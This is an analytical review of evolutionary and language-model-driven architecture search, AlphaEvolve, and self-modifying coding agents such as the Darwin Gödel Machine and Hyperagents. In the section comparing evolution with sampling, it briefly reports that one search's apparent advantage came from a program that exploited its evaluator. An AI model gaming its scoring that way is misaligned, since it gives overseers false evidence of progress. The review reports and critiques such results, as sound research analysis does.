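| Large evolved model | 1.1 billion | 86 | 5.7 | 59.0 |

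Evolution made the large model's cache 37% smaller than the hybrid's at equal quality. Thomas and colleagues emphasise that it is about 90% smaller than the Transformer's, but the hybrid's cache was already 83% smaller without any search. The 37% reduction is still useful because the design kept its advantage when the team doubled its depth and widened it, whereas many searched designs lose theirs. Of the four small evolved models in the main results, the table shows the most favourable. The other three had caches of 22 or 23 MB, 8 to 12% below the hybrid's.

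The gain in quality is harder to judge. On Winogrande, one of the five small-model benchmarks, all models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. About two thirds of the evolved model's lead over the hybrid came from another benchmark, a set of science questions. The main results also don't include random designs from the same space, so it is unclear how much evolution contributed beyond the well-chosen parts. Even the largest model trained on only 40 billion tokens, whereas commercial models train on trillions. STAR's experimental models are good evidence that evolution can reduce memory use in small models, but they provide little evidence about models of commercial size.

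NVIDIA used a similar approach for small models designed to respond quickly. *Nemotron-Flash* (2025) describes an evolutionary search over combinations of attention, recurrences and feed-forward networks. The main search optimised for low latency, and a second optimised for quality at a given number of weights. NVIDIA reports that the second design beat every comparison model of about 500 million weights by at least 1.2 percentage points on commonsense reasoning. The final Nemotron-Flash models also use a new way of normalising weights during training, which improves accuracy by itself, so their performance can't be attributed to the search alone.

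### Cutting down a trained model

Evolving a model with 70 billion weights would require training hundreds of candidates, each very expensive to train. In *Puzzle*, Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) avoided this by starting from a trained model and looking for parts that could be removed. Their method does not use evolution.

The parent was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. For each layer, the search may keep the attention, choose one of three versions with smaller caches, replace it with a single linear step or leave it out. The feed-forward network may keep its full width, shrink to one of six smaller widths (87% down to 10%), become a linear step or disappear. That makes 6 × 9 = 54 options per layer and $54^{80}$, or about $10^{138}$, possible models. The method has four steps:

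1. Train each replacement part separately to imitate the part it replaces. It receives the parent's own signals as input, and its loss is the squared difference between its output and the original part's output, divided by the average square of the original output.
2. Score how well each part works as a replacement, and record its memory use and running time.
3. Choose one option per layer so that the total score is as high as possible within set limits on memory, latency and throughput, the amount of text produced per second.
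4. Assemble the chosen parts and train the whole model to imitate the parent.

Attention and feed-forward parts train independently of each other. For 80 layers this means at most (6 + 9) × 80 = 1,200 parts, where training every pair together would take 4,320. Step 3 is a problem in integer programming, the branch of mathematics that deals with optimal yes-or-no choices. With a single limit $C$, a simplified version is

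$$\max_{x} \sum_{i,j} s_{ij}\, x_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\, x_{ij} \le C, \quad \sum_j x_{ij} = 1 \ \text{for each layer } i$$

where $x_{ij}$ is 1 if layer $i$ uses option $j$ and 0 otherwise, $s_{ij}$ is that option's score and $c_{ij}$ its cost. Existing software can solve such problems without assembling or training a single complete candidate. In exchange, the formula treats the damage done by different replacements as if it simply added up. In a real network the errors of one layer feed into the next, and a part that trained on the parent's signals has never learned to cope with them. Bercovich and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on step 4 to repair it.

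The method produced Nemotron-51B, with 51 billion weights, and later Nemotron-49B from a newer Llama model. By NVIDIA's measurements, each has 2.17 times the throughput of its parent, keeps 98.4% of its parent's benchmark accuracy and fits on one H100 data-centre processor. The search and final training used at most 45 billion tokens, about 0.3% of what the parent had needed. Many of Nemotron-51B's layers have reduced attention or none, and NVIDIA had to extend its own software to run such an irregular network efficiently. The company released both models publicly. Throughput on a real processor is much stronger evidence than an operation count or a simulated latency. The accuracy figure is an average, which can hide larger losses on particular tasks.

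Later projects at NVIDIA follow the same plan with other search methods. Jet-Nemotron (2025) keeps the feed-forward weights of a trained model fixed. Its search selects which layers keep full attention and which type of linear attention, a variant that needs less computation, replaces it in the rest. The team also designed a new linear attention block. They reported that their models generate text up to about 50 times as fast as full-attention models of similar accuracy.

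*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), released in October 2026, cuts a model of 120 billion weights down to 74 billion, of which about nine billion are active for any one token. Its developers began with the memory of the intended device and worked out how many weights would fit. They then used a method called Star Elastic, which is unrelated to STAR and works by gradient descent. A small additional network, the router, decides which parts of the parent to keep. It trains on the sum

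$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{budget}}$$

where the first term measures how far the smaller model's output departs from the parent's, the second measures how far the model misses its size target, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The remaining weights train at the same time, but only on the first term. Architecture search and compression thus become a single training run.

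Such searches no longer need a large company's resources. *DASH* (2026) presents a gradient-based search for hybrid attention that takes minutes on one graphics processor, and *LLMForge* (2026) searches for language models suited to small devices.

### Efficiency more than invention

The clearest gains from language-model searches since 2024 are in memory and speed, at roughly equal quality. These gains came from rearranging, sharing, shrinking or removing parts that people had already designed. The Puzzle search could choose only simpler versions of the parts in its parent model. STAR had more freedom and produced new combinations of layers, but the designs it evolved for quality and size tended to use familiar parts, such as short convolutions and an existing memory-saving form of attention. Primer came closer to inventing something, although its two main changes are small. Thomas and colleagues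 concede that current architectures came mostly from manual work.

Evolutionary search accounts for even less of this record. It produced the Evolved Transformer, Primer, STAR's models and Nemotron-Flash, all small by current standards. NVIDIA used integer programming and gradient descent for the much larger released models.

Part of the reason is probably that new kinds of layer take more computation to test. Memory use and speed are easy to measure, and a design derived from a trained parent can start with good weights and learn to imitate the parent. A new kind of layer has no parent, and its advantages may appear only after long training at a large size. Evolution from basic operations did poorly on the harder of Woehrle and colleagues' two datasets.

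Search spaces also limit what architecture search can find, though less so in systems such as AlphaEvolve and ASI-Arch, where a language model writes the candidates as program code.

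## Language models as the source of new designs

The searches described so far change designs blindly. The AmoebaNet search, for example, made random changes using only eight operations that people had supplied. When a language model makes the changes, the design can be ordinary program code. The model receives an existing program with its score and writes a new version, which the search runs and scores as before.

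When a language model writes the new designs, the search space contains every program it can write, including layers that nobody thought to list. The model also draws on what it learned in training, so it will probably try a known remedy when a network overfits. Most of the programs it writes run, whereas random edits to source code usually break it. Older methods of evolving programs therefore relied on hand-written mutation rules, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe as hard to design. Language models make errors too, but far fewer. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, had a model write 8,000 programs from scratch for planning data transfers between clouds. On this task, which they single out as difficult, 38% of the programs returned an error.

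A language model's prior knowledge may also bias the search towards familiar ideas. Its proposals can each take tens of thousands of tokens, whereas a random mutation takes almost no computation.

### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs. A person supplies a starting program, marks the blocks of code that the system may change, and writes a function that runs the program and returns its scores. Novikov and colleagues illustrate the cycle with a program that trains an image classifier:

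1. The software draws a parent from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and some instructions. In the example, the parent's network classifies 86.2% of images correctly and an earlier program's network 79.6%.
3. A language model replies with a list of edits, each giving a passage to find and the text to put in its place. Here it increases the number of blocks of layers from three to six and adds weight decay, which discourages large weights and so limits overfitting.
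4. The software applies the edits and runs the scoring function on the child, which in this case means training the new network.
5. The child goes into the database with its scores and output.

Step 3 uses two Gemini models. The smaller one produces many proposals quickly, and the larger one occasionally contributes a better one. Testing can proceed in stages, with harder tests only for programs that did well on the easier ones, so AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 hours of computation on a single candidate. Its predecessor, FunSearch, evolved one function of up to 20 lines and used millions of samples, whereas AlphaEvolve edits whole files and needs thousands of samples.

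The database combines ideas from two older methods. MAP-Elites sorts designs into categories and keeps the best in each, and island models let several populations evolve mostly separately. Both preserve lower-scoring programs that do something different.

The scoring function may return several scores, and a language model can add grades for qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity. NSGA-II uses scores only for selection, whereas AlphaEvolve also includes them in the prompt, which can give the model both a fast program and an accurate one to combine. Novikov and colleagues found that even when they cared about only one metric, optimising several often improved results on it. They suggest this may be because programs that excel in different ways lead the model to write more varied candidates.

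### Gains in Google's own computing

One of AlphaEvolve's simplest results helps assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if half its processors are idle. The evolved rule gives each suitable machine the score

$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

where $c$ is the share of the machine's free processors that the job needs and $m$ the share of its free memory. The last two terms add up to least when $c$ and $m$ are equal. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 GB free scores −3, while one with 4 processors and 64 GB free scores about −4.9. The job goes to the first machine, where a second such job would use up processors and memory together. On the other machine, two such jobs would take all the processors and leave 48 GB stranded.

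Google tested the rule in a simulator, then on recent workloads not used in the search, and finally across its data centres. It reports that the rule recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average.

AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models that writes its proposals. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. For a kernel that multiplies matrices, AlphaEvolve found a better rule for dividing the work into pieces. The search used half of the matrix shapes that engineers had collected, and the other half was used to test the rule. The kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the experts' rule, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had taken up only about a twentieth of training time, which limits how much time further improvements to it could save.

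Other changes sped up an attention kernel by 32% and removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips, although Novikov and colleagues add that the usual chip-design software independently found the same saving. The system made its own model, Gemini, cheaper to train, but none of these changes altered Gemini's layers or the values of its weights.

All of these figures come from Google, and outsiders can't inspect the machines and workloads behind them. The deployment and the separate test data make them more credible than a benchmark score alone, but some details are inconsistent. The white paper says the work on kernels used to take several months, while Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says weeks. The mathematical results are easier to check because Google published them. They include a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications,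 one fewer than the previous best method of this kind, from 1969.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing AI chips. It also reported that AlphaEvolve had found better rules for managing a cache in two days, a task that had taken people months, and that the payments company Klarna had doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. These are again company claims. Google offered the system to cloud customers in a private preview in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and made it generally available in July 2026.

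People contribute more than the cycle suggests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve (2026), found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions.

### New layers for language models

Language models had guided searches over network architectures before AlphaEvolve, as Novikov and colleagues acknowledge. The best-known later attempt is ASI-Arch, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) presented in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. It searched for new forms of linear attention, which uses a memory of fixed size. Language-model agents repeatedly proposed a design, ran the experiment, analysed the result and updated their records. Xu and colleagues claimed that 1,773 experiments produced 105 state-of-the-art architectures. They compared these with two established designs,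 DeltaNet and Mamba2, and the best new architecture's improvement over DeltaNet was nearly three times Mamba2's.

*ASI-Evolve* (2026) gives a more modest account of a search with the same two totals, reporting that 105 designs surpassed DeltaNet in the verification phase. Surpassing DeltaNet doesn't make a design state of the art, since it could still be worse than Mamba2, which also beats DeltaNet in Xu and colleagues' own comparison. With so many attempts, some narrow wins may also be due to chance. The best new design's gain over DeltaNet was nearly three times Mamba2's, but that ratio doesn't show how large the gain was. If Mamba2 had been 0.2 points better than DeltaNet, the best new design would have been less than 0.6 points better.

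The agents had access from the start to about 150 notes drawn from 100 papers, so earlier human research helped the search. Only five of the 105 designs went on to large-scale validation. The experiments show that agents can produce many working variants of a well-studied type of layer, but it is much less certain how many of these improve on the best human designs.

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a shorter search that evaluated 63 candidates in 80 iterations. The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, has two memories: a matrix, whose contribution depends on the current query, and a vector, which contributes the same information to every query. Together they predict a value for each token. The vector learns from the prediction error first, and the matrix then fits the remaining error. For example, if the correct value is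 10 and the prediction is 6, the error is 4. If the vector's update accounts for 1 of that, the matrix fits the other 3.

The team trained this design and three existing ones at about 1.3 billion weights, a larger scale than in the search, and reports that the new design remained effective. Testing one selected design at a larger scale is more informative than counting wins at a small scale. The new design extends one of the three existing ones, so it is closer to a refinement than to a new kind of layer.

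Agents can also design networks that control other algorithms. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), one agent rewrites an optimisation program, including the neural network that controls it, while a second agent rewrites both the first agent's instructions and its own. Each candidate network gets five rounds of training during the search, a common proxy for full training, and the final network gets 20.

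### Evolution against repeated sampling

Random search was the control for ordinary architecture search. When a language model proposes the designs, the equivalent control is independent sampling, which means giving the model the same task many times and keeping the best program. A good model may do well this way without a population or archive.

Novikov and colleagues ran a similar control on two mathematical tasks, switching off evolution by giving the model the same initial program every time. Averaged over three runs per setting, the full system did significantly better at the same share of the computing budget. However, both tasks benefit from a long series of improvements; the matrix-multiplication result, for example, took 15 successive mutations.

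Many other comparisons give evolution and sampling the same number of candidates, which favours evolution. A prompt for evolution contains the program to be edited and part of the archive, while a prompt for independent sampling contains only the task. Oved and colleagues calculated the cost from the logs of 600 runs, covering three evolutionary systems and five tasks. One evolutionary proposal used as many tokens as 5.7 independent samples on average. If each sample has a 1% chance of solving a problem, ten samples succeed with probability

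$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.10$$

but for the price of ten proposals one can buy 57 samples, which succeed with probability 0.44.

The table shows the best score from evolution divided by the best score from sampling, first with equal numbers of candidates and then with equal numbers of tokens. The ranges cover the three evolutionary systems.

| Task | Samples for the price of one proposal | Equal candidates | Equal tokens |
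|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 6.0 | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Data transfer between clouds | 5.8 | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Circle packing | 4.6 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 7.2 | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| Scheduling for language models | 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The largest apparent advantage in the raw data, a factor of five on transaction scheduling, came from a program that exploited the evaluator. It fell to a factor of 1.02 once Oved and colleagues excluded such programs. Evolution helped substantially only on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues explain that editing a good program keeps producing improvements on this problem, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt is almost as good.

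They consider their margins lower bounds, since evolution was still improving when they ran out of independent samples to compare it with. Small margins may also matter a lot. AlphaEvolve's circle-packing record beat the previous one by only 0.07%, so a 1% advantage on that task could decide whether a search sets a record.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested a second, sequential baseline that helps to explain these results. The model writes a set of programs, sees a random selection of those that ran, writes another set, and repeats. It can build on earlier work, but better programs are no more likely to be selected. They compared both baselines with ShinkaEvolve, a more elaborate evolutionary system, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per method for each problem. Independent sampling matched or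 beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the sequential baseline did so on six. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so these counts are uncertain.

On the Heilbronn problem, independent sampling reached 0.0334, ShinkaEvolve 0.0356 and the sequential baseline 0.0365, which matches AlphaEvolve's published result. On circle packing, independent sampling fell short of the old record, while the other two passed it. Access to earlier programs seems to help on both problems, but the results provide little evidence that selection by fitness does. The pattern was similar in ten machine-learning competitions, where independent sampling equalled or beat a specialised evolutionary system in only two and the sequential baseline did so in six.

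How people set up a problem often mattered more than the search method. On one problem from mathematical analysis, AlphaEvolve and all three methods in the study lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem so that the search covered more functions, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large. Hints in the prompt also had a strong effect. ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in all three runs with expert hints and in one of three without them.

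Some studies give clearer evidence for evolution. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) evolved programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. With 64 proposals per run and ten runs per method, evolution kept improving while prompting alone gained little after the first few proposals. The comparison matched the number of proposals rather than tokens, so prompting alone probably used fewer tokens. *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) matched tokens, and its system, which reorganises a team of agents when progress stalls, beat strong coding agents on four kernel-speedup tasks. But the study ran each main setting only twice, and the agents its system beat could already improve their code step by step.

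Even on a fair budget, the ranking of methods can change with the number of runs. Oved, Pony and colleagues found in *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) that on one task, the method that looked worst with a single run was the best when each method had 40 runs and kept its best result. Archives and populations are worth using when good solutions need many successive improvements. Otherwise, it may be better to use the tokens on fresh attempts.

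### A search procedure the agent can revise

In most of these systems, people fix the rules for choosing parents and keeping candidates. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent that runs the search rewrite those rules, along with its memory, diagnostic tools and instructions to helper agents. The agent first decides how many candidates to try, then examines the results and either continues or changes its procedure. It keeps all earlier candidates when it makes a change, and it can undo the change later. It cannot alter the official scoring function or the limit of 100 candidates per task.

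The agent changed its procedure on all 21 test tasks, between two and 22 times each. In circle packing, the best program's result depended on how long the program had run, so later programs couldn't reproduce it. The agent began storing the best arrangement as numbers, which ended a run of 17 attempts without progress. It also made mistakes, such as writing a survival rule backwards in one task and keeping the five weakest candidates. After correcting the rule, it brought back a discarded program that became an ancestor of the eventual winner.

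Ahmed and colleagues compared Organon with three evolutionary systems, using the same main language model and number of candidates for each. Organon scored best on all ten programming-contest problems, with an average 20.5% above the strongest competitor's. It also produced the fastest code on three of four kernel tasks. It came first on one of three mathematical problems and last or second to last on the other two. All four systems tied exactly on the language-model scheduling task, which suggests that the task has a ceiling and that the tie between evolution and sampling in the table above is weak evidence about either method.

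The contest results are impressive, but they don't show that revising the procedure caused them. The comparison didn't give each system the same number of tokens, and Organon's agent uses extra tokens to study results and write changes. The comparison also left out simple sampling, although both of Gideoni and colleagues' baselines beat ShinkaEvolve, one of Organon's three competitors, on eight of the same ten contest problems. On 14 of the 21 tasks, at least 70% of the improvement came after the first revision. But that revision typically came after only four of up to 100 candidates, so most of the improvement would probably have come later anyway. Ahmed and colleagues leave repeated runs and tests with individual revisions removed to future work.

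## Systems that rewrite their own code

Organon's agent can revise how it searches, but it searches for contest solutions or fast kernels, not for a better version of itself. Several teams have applied the same kind of search to an agent's own harness. An edit that makes a coding agent a better programmer may also make it better at editing itself. Much of the interest in such systems comes from this possibility, though the evidence for it is still limited.

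### What counts as self-reference

A system is self-referential when the program that makes a change is also the program it changes. Even a code formatter can meet this definition by reformatting its own source code. For improvement to build on itself, the edited version must also make the next edit, and the first edit must affect how well it does so.

Ren and colleagues date the first concrete algorithms of this kind to 1987, when Jürgen Schmidhuber described a system that generates and tests modified descendants of itself. Early systems had to search among low-level instructions or raw network weights, whereas current ones use a language model to make the edits.

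Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, explain the appeal of self-reference. When a fixed agent improves another agent, the fixed agent's design limits what the pair can achieve. A third agent could improve the improver, but the third agent's design would set the limit, and so on without end. A program that edits itself avoids this regress because it doesn't need another agent to improve it.

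In ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), the project behind Meta Agent Search, the agent that writes the other agents never changes, so the system is not quite self-referential.

STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer of Zelikman and colleagues (2024), uses a program called an improver, which calls a language model to produce better solutions to given tasks. The improver's score depends on the quality of those solutions. STOP also has the improver rewrite its own code, but the programs that solve the tasks are separate, so the system is only partly self-referential. Zhang and colleagues object that such tasks may not require the same skills as self-improvement. For example, an improver scored on delivery routes might score higher with a hint about routes that doesn't help it edit its own code. In their Darwin Gödel Machine, a single program both solves programming tasks and edits itself.

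### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The search begins with one deliberately simple agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and replacing whole files. The main test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks that each supply a code repository and a description of a needed change; people have checked that every task is solvable. In each of 80 rounds, the system does the following:

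1. It picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance rises roughly in proportion to its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. In a simplified version, the weight is the score divided by one more than the number of children. An agent that solves 40% of its tasks and has three children then gets a weight of 10, while one that solves 20% and has none gets 20. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance.
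2. A language model reads the logs of the parent's tests, looks for the causes of its failures and proposes one feature to add.
3. The parent receives the proposal as an ordinary programming task, except that the repository is its own code. The edited copy is the child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code at all. If it can, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the two best agents in the archive, it attempts another 140, for 200 in total.
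5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive, even with a low score. Otherwise the system discards it.

The best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, about level with the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced, but below the best proprietary agents. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of shorter tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The full-set figures are the better estimate, because the search picked its best agent using the 50 tasks.

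Most of the changes would be familiar to a software engineer. The agent learned to view a file by line numbers and to replace a particular string instead of the whole file. It also began to make several attempts at a task and to use another call to a language model to choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues tested the two main ideas, self-reference and the archive, by removing them one at a time. In one version, the original agent did all the editing, much as in ADAS. It improved its children at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This is the more direct test of self-reference, and it suggests that better agents were also better editors. The other version had no archive and always edited the latest working agent, so one bad edit made all later progress harder. The full system could go back to an earlier agent or persist with a weak one. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent included two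 agents that scored below their parents, at rounds 4 and 56.

The evolved harnesses also worked outside the conditions in which they had evolved. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the model | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Polyglot, after evolution on SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |
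| SWE-bench, after evolution on Polyglot | 20.0 | 24.5 |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the one evolved on Polyglot itself. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker, perhaps because Polyglot tasks mostly involve a single file and give little practice in navigating a large repository.

A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and incurred what Zhang and colleagues call significant costs for model use. The agents could not edit the model's weights, the choice of parents or the archive. They also could not edit the diagnosis in step 2, as Zhang and colleagues point out in *Hyperagents*. People had written the procedure that turned test logs into an instruction about what to improve, and it stayed the same even as the agents got better at carrying out improvements.

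### Judging parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents favours agents with high scores, but a high-scoring agent may not have good children. Suppose agent A solves 40% of its tasks and its children solve about 30%, while agent B solves 35% and its children about 45%. The rule slightly favours A, although B is the better ancestor. A may owe its score to many special cases that make every later edit harder. B may have a cleaner file editor that makes little difference on the test tasks but helps with rewriting a harness.

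The Huxley-Gödel Machine (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by selecting ancestors based on the combined success of their descendants, according to the summary in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). This approach is consistent with the two dips in the Darwin Gödel Machine's best line, where a lower-scoring child later led to a better agent. Its drawback is that judging an agent this way requires it to produce several descendants, all of which need testing.

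Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, make a different change to the family tree. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a useful tool found in one branch is out of reach of the others. Their system picks two parents at a time, and each parent edits itself after reading the code changes, failed attempts and logs of both. It chooses the parents with the highest value of

$$\text{score} \times \sqrt{\text{novelty}}$$

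where novelty measures how much the set of tasks an agent solves differs from those of its four most similar neighbours. An agent with a score of 0.5 and a novelty of 0.04 gets 0.10, and one with a score of 0.4 and a novelty of 0.09 gets 0.12, so a fairly unusual agent can overtake a better one.

The system scored 71.0% on SWE-bench, compared with 56.7% for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced the same number of agents. On Polyglot, it scored 88.3%, compared with 68.3%. Each agent read two sets of records instead of one, so the group method may have used more tokens for the same number of agents.

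The overall rise on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 71.0%, is weaker evidence about the harness, because Weng and colleagues switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of the run. They made the same switch for the competing method, which keeps that comparison fair, but part of the rise must come from the better model. Their comparison with human-designed agents has a similar problem, because those agents ran on GPT-5.

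### Making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on its test tasks and its self-edits both being programming. An agent that gets better at writing poetry doesn't thereby get better at rewriting its own code. *Hyperagents* addresses this by putting two agents into one editable program. A task agent does the work under test, and a meta agent edits the program. The meta agent can edit both the task agent and itself, including how it decides what to change. Otherwise the search works much like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, with an archive and a fixed rule for choosing parents.

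This more general design did about as well as its predecessor on programming, with a median of 26.7% on the full Polyglot set over five runs, up from 8.4%. It was also tested in paper review and robotics. In paper review, the agent had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In robotics, it had to write a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns. The robot had to walk forward during the search, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. That requires jumping, so a formula that rewarded walking would not work.

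Every method ran five times for 100 rounds. The table shows median scores on held-out tasks, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| With a meta agent that never changes | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
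| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates the improvement in reviewing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the starting program scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format. Each answer is either "accept" or "reject", so random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5. For the other methods with a median of zero, the best agent in most runs never produced usable answers either, so the comparison partly measures which methods discovered the format. Besides fixing the format, the hyperagents replaced a vague instruction to be rigorous with checklists and decision rules.

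The most informative comparison is with the last row, where people rewrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's diagnosis step to suit each new field. The hyperagents had higher medians in both fields, but neither difference was statistically significant. Letting the system edit its own improvement procedure therefore saved people the work of customising it by hand, without clearly producing better agents.

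A further experiment tested whether the meta agents had learned anything general about improving agents. The new task was to grade solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, with human experts' marks as the standard. From the earlier runs, Zhang and colleagues chose meta agents whose descendants had improved most, giving less weight to improvements that came many generations later. They stopped these meta agents from changing any further and gave each 50 rounds to produce a good grader.

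The median gain was 0.0 with the original meta agent and task agent. It was 0.100 when only the task agent was evolved, 0.620 when only the meta agent was evolved, and 0.630 when both were. So almost all the benefit came from the meta agent, the part of the program that makes improvements. However, the graders again started at zero because of the format, so part of the gain came from fixing that.

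The evolved meta agents had given themselves a record of past scores and a written memory. One note described a version that had become too harsh on papers. A later note described a correction that had gone too far, with 94% of papers accepted and accuracy down to 52%. The next edit was an attempt to combine the strengths of the two better versions. The original meta agent had no such notes and had to work out each edit from scratch using the test results.

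### AIDE²

Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI, a company that makes AI research agents, built AIDE² to improve an agent that does research engineering, such as training a model, speeding up an algorithm or improving another agent's harness. The system has two loops. In the inner loop, the research agent works on a set of tasks, each with a fixed dollar budget. It receives a score for every attempt, then submits one solution per task. The system tests that solution on data the agent has never seen, and the agent's grade is the average result over all tasks. In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier versions and their grades and rewrites the best one. The new version replaces the old one if it gets a higher grade.

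The agent doing the rewriting can see the grade, but the research agent cannot. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites had beaten the current best on the scores the research agent could see, and failed only on the hidden grade.

In an eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by Weco's production agent, which its staff had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues then compared the agents on four benchmarks that were not used in the search. "Version 47" and "version 85" are the agents accepted at steps 47 and 85, and higher scores are better.

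| Benchmark | Starting agent | Version 47 | Version 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather simulation) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

Version 85 outperforms the starting agent on every benchmark, so it is unlikely that the search just overfitted to its own tasks. Its lead over the human-built agent is less convincing. On ALE-Bench, the human-built agent did no better than the simple agent from which the search started, so it was a weak baseline. On FML-Bench, where the human-built agent ranks among the strongest that others have tested, version 85 only matched it. WeatherBench 2 consists of one task with three runs, and the human-built agent's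 results varied widely between them.

The starting agent always worked on its best solution so far and put its entire history into every prompt. Version 85 divides its effort among five strategies, from cautious edits to complete rewrites, and every five steps it tries to improve the best solution with a different strategy. It also replaces the history with a short summary, which made its prompts between seven and about 50 times shorter by the end of a run. In runs with a fixed budget, shorter prompts leave room for more attempts. Another addition, a rule for avoiding solutions with lucky scores, never changed which solution the agent submitted.

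AIDE² is less self-referential than Weco's description of it suggests. In the main run, Weco's human-built agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, did all the rewriting. The agent it rewrote ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Each accepted version became the starting point for the next edit, but none was used as the editor. By the definition above, the run belongs with ADAS, even though the two agents share the same basic design. Weco also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the kind of agent that the paper reports improving. The comparisons are detailed and include unfavourable findings, but the only independent people involved were the benchmark designers.

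### Whether the gains compound

None of these results requires compounding, in which each improvement makes the next one easier to find. AIDE², for example, found seven improvements in a row with an editor that never got better. The argument for compounding depends on three premises: that skill at the tasks is also skill at self-editing, that gains carry over to new conditions, and that the system gets better at finding improvements at least as fast as they become harder to find.

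Zhang and colleagues say the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on a key assumption that agents that are better at their tasks are also better at editing themselves. This assumption has some support in programming, where the version with a fixed editor performed worse. It fails outside programming, as the original Darwin Gödel Machine's results in paper review and robotics show. The Huxley-Gödel Machine was built because the link between the two skills may be weak even among coding agents.

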